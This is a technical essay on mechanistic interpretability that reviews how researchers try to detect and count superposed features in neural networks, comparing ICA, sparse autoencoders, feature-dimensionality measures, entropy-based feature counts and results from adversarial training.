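A test for superposition has to count features, or at least show that they outnumber the dimensions, and its result should stay the same when someone rotates the axes. Counting the things each neuron responds to meets neither requirement. Several other measures do better, but most require information that researchers lack for trained networks, such as the true feature directions.

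### A complete basis against a larger dictionary

If a layer's neurons are merely misaligned with its features, some complete basis, a set of exactly m axes, will give each feature its own axis. A method that finds the best complete basis should then describe the layer about as well as a dictionary with many more entries. If the layer has more features than dimensions, m axes are too few and the larger dictionary should do better.

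Independent component analysis (ICA) is a standard way to look for such a basis. It finds directions along which the activations vary independently and do not follow a bell curve. Suppose two independent sparse features, f₁ and f₂, lie at 45° to the neuron axes. Each neuron then carries a mixture of the two, and such a mixture is usually closer to a bell curve than either feature alone. ICA rotates the axes until the values along them look least like bell curves, which recovers f₁ and f₂. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, cannot recover them if they have equal variance, because the activations then vary equally in every direction. Rotating the activations before applying ICA rotates the directions it finds in the same way, so the test does not depend on the neuron axes.

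Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They automatically scored the interpretability of 150 directions each from SAEs, ICA, PCA, the original axes and a random set. In the residual stream, the SAE directions scored far higher overall, but their lead shrank in later layers. They were comparable to ICA in layer 4 and offered almost no improvement in the final layer.

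This comparison is too weak to show that superposition is limited to the early layers. ICA converged slowly, so the researchers fitted it on only about 4 million activation vectors, while they fitted PCA on as much data as the SAEs. The score also rates directions one at a time. In a layer with 500 dimensions and 5,000 features, ICA might find 500 of the features and an SAE all 5,000, yet the two methods would score the same if the directions were equally easy to explain.

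A better comparison would count the active entries each method needs to describe an input. Reconstruction error alone is not enough, because any m independent directions can rebuild every activation vector exactly. For five features arranged as a pentagon, a dictionary with five entries needs one entry when one feature is active. With any two axes, at least three of the five features need both. However, a large dictionary can also reduce the number of active entries without superposition. For example, a two-dimensional layer might have only two features, "red" and "triangle", with perpendicular directions. If they often occur together, an extra entry for red triangles replaces two active entries with one.

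ICA has also been developed less than SAEs. *ICA Lens* (2026) notes that ICA lacked stable fitting recipes, annotation protocols and task-level evaluations for language models. It provides a more stable fitting procedure and a broader set of tests. The 2023 result may therefore understate what a complete basis can do.

### Compound words in early layers

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looked for superposition directly by studying features that a language model probably has in very large numbers, namely those for word pairs with a meaning of their own, such as "social security". The model receives the two words separately and has to combine them to represent that meaning. There are far too many such pairs for each to have its own neuron. Their features are also easy to pack together because only one pair can end at any given word, so two are never active at once.

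For each of 21 word pairs, the researchers collected 2,000 text excerpts that ended with the pair, 4,000 in which a different word followed the first, and 4,000 in which a different word preceded the second. Many single neurons could distinguish a pair almost perfectly in these excerpts. On a much wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated word sequences. But adding up the activations of three neurons that all responded to "social security" separated it almost perfectly from every other word combination the researchers observed, because the unrelated sequences that activated them were different.

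The paper presents this as the first example of neuron superposition in a real language model. But by the standard in its appendix, conclusive evidence requires more features than neurons. The experiment tested only 21 word pairs, and each layer of Pythia 1B, one of the models it used, has 8,192 neurons. Adler and colleagues' small network used similar overlapping codes even though it had twice as many neurons as it needed.

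The appendix offers two arguments to close the gap. The first is that internet text contains an extremely long tail of facts and phrases. GPT-3, for example, can probably recognize more people than the 5 million neurons it has. This is plausible, but the things a model can respond to need not each have their own direction. A model could represent a person as a combination of sex, occupation and nationality. The paper warns about this problem elsewhere, noting that a probe for living female footballers might need three neurons simply because "living", "female" and "plays football" have one each.

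The second argument is that the neuron axes are meaningful, so the model would have given each feature its own neuron if it had enough neurons. To support this, the researchers compared the 50 best neurons for detecting each pair with the 50 best directions from random bases, and found that the neurons were more accurate. This shows some alignment with the axes, but not that training would have separated the features completely. In small networks with spare neurons, training often failed to do so.

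The researchers also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. In small networks, superposition tends to produce large input weights and strongly negative biases, which cut off interference. Pythia models had this combination mostly in the first quarter of their layers. But a neuron that detects a word pair needs a negative bias even without superposition, like the −1 in the one-neuron detectors that Adler and colleagues' network could have used. The pattern in early layers is therefore consistent with either superposition or a large number of ordinary pair detectors.

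### Measures based on known feature directions

In small artificial networks, researchers know W and can calculate superposition from it. The simplest measure is the squared weight norm per dimension, which Chaudhari and colleagues used to estimate the number of stored features per dimension:

‖W‖²/m = (‖w₁‖² + ‖w₂‖² + … + ‖w_d‖²)/m

Elhage and colleagues measured dimensions per feature in networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions. As they made the features sparser, the value tended to stay at 1 and then at ½, where the network stored features in antipodal pairs.

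Rotation doesn't change this measure, but the measure works only if the vectors of stored features have lengths close to 1. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained networks that stored 160 very sparse features in 20 dimensions. The features' vectors had an average squared length of 1.40, so the measure would give 11.2 features per dimension instead of the actual 8.

Elhage and colleagues' second measure, feature dimensionality, gives each feature its own score, and Chaudhari and colleagues used it to detect shared dimensions:

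Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / [(ŵᵢ·w₁)² + (ŵᵢ·w₂)² + … + (ŵᵢ·w_d)²]

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature that overlaps with no other has a score of 1, each member of an antipodal pair has ½, and each of three directions 120° apart has 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. In Elhage and colleagues' networks, the scores clustered around these and a few other fractions, such as ¾ for a tetrahedron and ⅖ for a pentagon.

Feature dimensionality is useful for describing how features share space, but the scores cannot add up to more than m, the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues credit this result to a 2022 study by Scherlis and colleagues. For example, the five features of a pentagon have scores that add up to 5 × ⅖ = 2. The sum therefore cannot show that there are more features than dimensions. A score below 1 shows that a feature overlaps with others, but features can overlap even when they don't outnumber the dimensions.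 Pertl and colleagues' overlap score has the same limitation.

Feature dimensionality also does not show how strongly a layer represents a feature. Dividing all the weights by a million leaves every score unchanged, and a tiny direction that overlaps with no other still scores 1. Bal warns about this problem and recommends checking the lengths as well, but Bal's example works only because it changes the formula, using wᵢ instead of ŵᵢ in the denominator. With the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶), the changed formula gives the tiny direction a score of 1. The original formula gives it almost 0, because the two long directions overlap with it.

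For the network with 160 features, the original formula also changes Bal's score for each feature, from 0.08 to about 0.11. The highest possible average is 20/160, or 0.125, so these features used most of the available space.

An undertrained network can also appear to have superposition. In Bal's networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions, every feature could have its own dimension. But at the highest sparsity, Bal's version of the score classified about 82 per cent of the features as superposed after 1,500 training steps, and none after 8,000. Very sparse features appear in few training examples, so the network takes longer to separate them.

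Shi and colleagues' packing degree counts the features in the largest set that meets both conditions of Prieto and colleagues' definition, overlap and recovery, and divides that count by m. The result depends on the decoder, the tolerance and the inputs, as does any claim of recovery. For an antipodal pair of rare features, the packing degree is 2 if any decoder is allowed, but 0 if the decoder must be linear and the tolerance is below ½.

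The next table compares the measures for rare features that have directions of length 1, allowing any decoder.

| Feature directions | Features per dimension | ‖W‖²/m | Dᵢ | Packing degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two at 90° in a plane, turned 45° from the neurons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two at 60° in a plane | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Two opposite directions on a line | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Three at 120° in a plane | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
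| The same three, plus a fourth perpendicular to their plane | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 for three, 1 for the fourth | 1 |

A packing degree above 1 means the layer has more readable features than dimensions. A layer can also have more readable features than dimensions when its packing degree is only 1. This happens in the last row, where the packing degree leaves out the fourth feature, which overlaps with no other.

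Shi and colleagues also define the superposition benefit as how much lower the reconstruction error is than it would be with the best set of perpendicular directions in the same number of dimensions. For the antipodal pair with each feature present 10 per cent of the time, the benefit is about 0.07, the difference between the errors of 0.09 and 0.02 calculated earlier. If the layer has at least as many dimensions as candidate features, perpendicular directions reduce the error to zero, so there is no benefit.

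### Effective features from SAE activations

All of these calculations require W. Measuring how many dimensions the activations vary in is no substitute, because the answer can never exceed m. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues abandoned an eigenvalue-based approach for this reason and instead proposed a measure based on SAEs in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025).

They train an SAE on a layer and add up each dictionary entry's activations over many inputs. Dividing an entry's total by the total for all entries gives its share, pᵢ. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, the same formula that Pertl and colleagues used to count effective axes:

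F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

F is 100 if 100 entries have equal shares of the activation, and close to 1 if one entry accounts for nearly all of it. Bereska and colleagues divide F by the number of neurons, N. They interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, so they take F/N above 1 to mean superposition. Rotating the activations and the SAE together leaves F unchanged.

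To test the measure, they trained 100 small networks that compressed 20 features into five neurons, with different levels of sparsity. They calculated reference values from the true weights, then trained SAEs with 40 entries on the activations and calculated F from those. The two sets of values correlated at 0.94. The squared weight norm did much worse on the SAEs' weights, giving 0.1 to 0.7 where they expected 1 to 4.

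A high correlation means that the measure ranks these networks well, but it doesn't establish that F/N passes 1 when features begin to outnumber dimensions. Suppose three features lie at 120° to each other in two dimensions, and an SAE finds exactly these three directions, with shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The entropy is 0.095 + 0.150 + 0.150, or about 0.394, so F is about 1.48 and F/N is about 0.74. By this measure, there is no superposition, although there are three features in two dimensions. With equal shares, F would be 3 and F/N would be 1.5.

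This happens because features with small shares add little to F. Bereska and colleagues give the example of an SAE with 1,000 interpretable features but only 50 effective ones, because most are rarely active. In a layer of 100 neurons, F/N would then be 0.5, even though there are ten times as many features as neurons. This is a serious weakness in a measure of superposition, since rare features are the ones that networks can pack together with the least interference.

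F is also not the number of neurons needed to avoid interference. Entropy describes how efficiently one can send a series of messages, one at a time, when some are more common than others. But keeping three features perpendicular takes three dimensions, no matter how rare two of them are.

The measure can also overstate superposition. If a layer has two perpendicular features on two neurons and the SAE splits each into two equally active entries, F is 4 and F/N is 2. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical SAE settings, not to count features literally.

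Their best support for the boundary at 1 comes from networks that reverse or sort short sequences. The uncompressed version had 45 dimensions, but the researchers found only about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. When they compressed the layer to fewer dimensions than that, performance fell and F/N did not rise above 1. They attribute this to the features being active on most inputs, which makes interference more harmful. The boundary may therefore be roughly right when all the features are common, but these results don't support it for rare ones.

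The dropout results come closest to separating polysemanticity from superposition. Small networks had to report whether a chosen group of four bits contained an odd number of ones. Increasing dropout lowered F by up to 50 per cent, most sharply in narrow networks. Marshall and Kirchner's theory predicts that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, because the network stores each feature redundantly. Bereska and colleagues suggest that these extra copies leave room for fewer features, so polysemanticity would rise while superposition falls, but they did not measure how polysemantic the neurons were. Accuracy also fell with dropout, so the networks may simply have learned less.

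They then applied the measure to Pythia-70M, using existing SAEs with 32,768 entries each. F was highest for MLP outputs and lowest for attention outputs. It rose in the early layers, fell in the middle ones, rose again and then fell at the end. It peaked in the second of the six MLPs, but the paper gives the peak as 10,000 effective features in a caption and 5,600 in the text.

The paper describes the higher value as 20 times the number of neurons. But these SAEs used the MLP's output, which has 512 coordinates, while the MLP has 2,048 neurons. The two values for the peak are therefore about 20 and 11 effective features per output coordinate, or about 5 and 3 per neuron. All these ratios are above 1, which would suggest superposition if each SAE entry were a separate feature of the network.

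### Conflicting results on adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input with small changes chosen to cause a network to make a mistake. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition might make networks vulnerable to these changes. If many features overlap with one important feature, small changes to all of them can add up to a large false reading of the important one. If they are right, training a network on adversarial examples to make it more robust should also reduce superposition.

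Gorton and Lewis tested this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), using proxies for superposition other than Bereska and colleagues' F. They found less superposition after adversarial training and concluded that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reproduced the reduction and found that it grew as features became sparser. The lengths of the feature directions showed that adversarially trained networks dropped more features.

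*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) varied the number of features per dimension. When a network had as many dimensions as features, 1,000 attempts produced no successful adversarial example. When the researchers kept the dimensions fixed and added features, accuracy under attack fell steadily. This is good evidence that superposition can cause vulnerability to adversarial attacks, at least in networks whose features the researchers chose.

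Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can either raise or lower F. They trained networks to classify images of handwritten digits, clothes and everyday objects. With two classes, F rose to up to twice its original value, while with ten classes it fell by up to 60 per cent. Wide networks tended to gain effective features and narrow ones to lose them. In ResNet-18, a deep image classifier, F fell by up to half in the early layers but increased up to fourfold in the late ones. This increase disappeared when they made the network a quarter as wide.

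They suggest that networks with spare capacity add features as a defence, while networks under pressure drop them. Some of their results don't fit this account. For instance, moderate adversarial training sometimes raised F, while stronger training lowered it below its starting value.

The findings conflict less than they seem to. Bereska and colleagues report F relative to its value before adversarial training, so a rise from 0.3 to 0.6 effective features per neuron would count as doubling, although neither value suggests superposition. In narrow networks on hard tasks, where superposition is more likely, F usually fell, as Gorton and Lewis would expect. F can also rise without any new features. If the shares in the earlier example change from 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 to one third each, F roughly doubles, from 1.48 to 3.

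### The output layer, where tokens are the features

Researchers can count features in a language model's output layer without an SAE if they accept tokens, the words and word fragments in the model's vocabulary, as features. Each token has its own vector, as in Park and colleagues' analysis of a model's last step. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, or about 65 tokens per dimension, and this ratio is the same in any basis.

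*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu et al., 2025) connects this crowding to scaling laws, the regular way a model's loss falls as the model grows. The paper associates representing features mainly with the token embeddings and the output layer, and learning functions and grammar with the layers between. It notes that earlier theories of scaling implicitly assumed weak superposition, with little sharing of dimensions. In the paper's small networks with strong superposition, loss was lower and fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions.

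A possible reason is that the squared inner product of two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, so doubling the number of dimensions halves the average squared interference. Shi and colleagues conclude that fits to language models support a connection between superposition and scaling, but that nobody has yet established the mechanism.

The output layer has an easier task than a layer that must store many features at once, because only one token comes next. Even in two dimensions, if the 50,257 token vectors were evenly spaced around a circle, each token would have the highest score for some activation vector. The model may also compute its scores from a smaller number of properties, such as language, topic and part of speech. The token count therefore clearly shows that the output layer has more directions than dimensions, but it doesn't show how many features the middle layers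 store.

### Why large SAE dictionaries don't settle the count

For those middle layers, the usual evidence is an SAE whose dictionary has many more entries than the layer has dimensions. The researcher chooses the dictionary's size, so a feature count is convincing only if it stops growing as the dictionary gets larger. Bereska and colleagues compare the problem to measuring a coastline, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter, because a larger dictionary may keep splitting the same features into finer ones.

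They tested this on the odd-or-even task with a network of 64 neurons and dictionaries from half to 16 times that size. With a sparsity penalty of at least 0.1, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, F kept growing, while a penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether. The task limits how many meaningful features this network can have, which helps researchers choose a sensible penalty. They have no such guide for a language model. Bereska and colleagues also warn that SAEs trained from different random starting points may give different counts for the same network.

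Accurate reconstruction doesn't reliably show that an SAE has learned the right dictionary. Bal trained SAEs with 128 entries on a network that stored 22 known features in eight dimensions. An SAE that used about 13 entries per input had a reconstruction error of 0.0003, but its dictionary contained a close match for only 11 per cent of the features. An SAE that used four entries had an error 34 times as large and matched every feature. A researcher who didn't know the features and chose the SAE with the lowest error would have picked the dictionary with the fewest matches.

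Even a close match can be misleading. In Bal's well-trained SAE, two of the 22 matching entries never activated when their feature was present. Dictionaries can also miss features. When Bal tested 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2, only seven had a close match. The number of entries is therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit on the number of features.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026) tested how much SAEs gain from learning their directions by comparing fully trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed at, or close to, its random starting values. It made 30 comparisons on each of three measures, using layers from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The fully trained SAEs explained significantly more of the variance in the activations in all 30 comparisons. Their advantage was significant in only 21 for detecting a concept from a single entry,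 and in 20 for editing the model's behaviour.

Each version had only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the versions were equally good. The consistent advantage in explained variance also suggests that training finds some real structure. But if largely random directions can do nearly as well at detecting concepts and editing behaviour, good results on those tests can't confirm that each entry is a feature of the network. We also can't infer the number of features from the number of entries, because a random dictionary can have 50,000 entries whether the layer has 500 features or 500,000.
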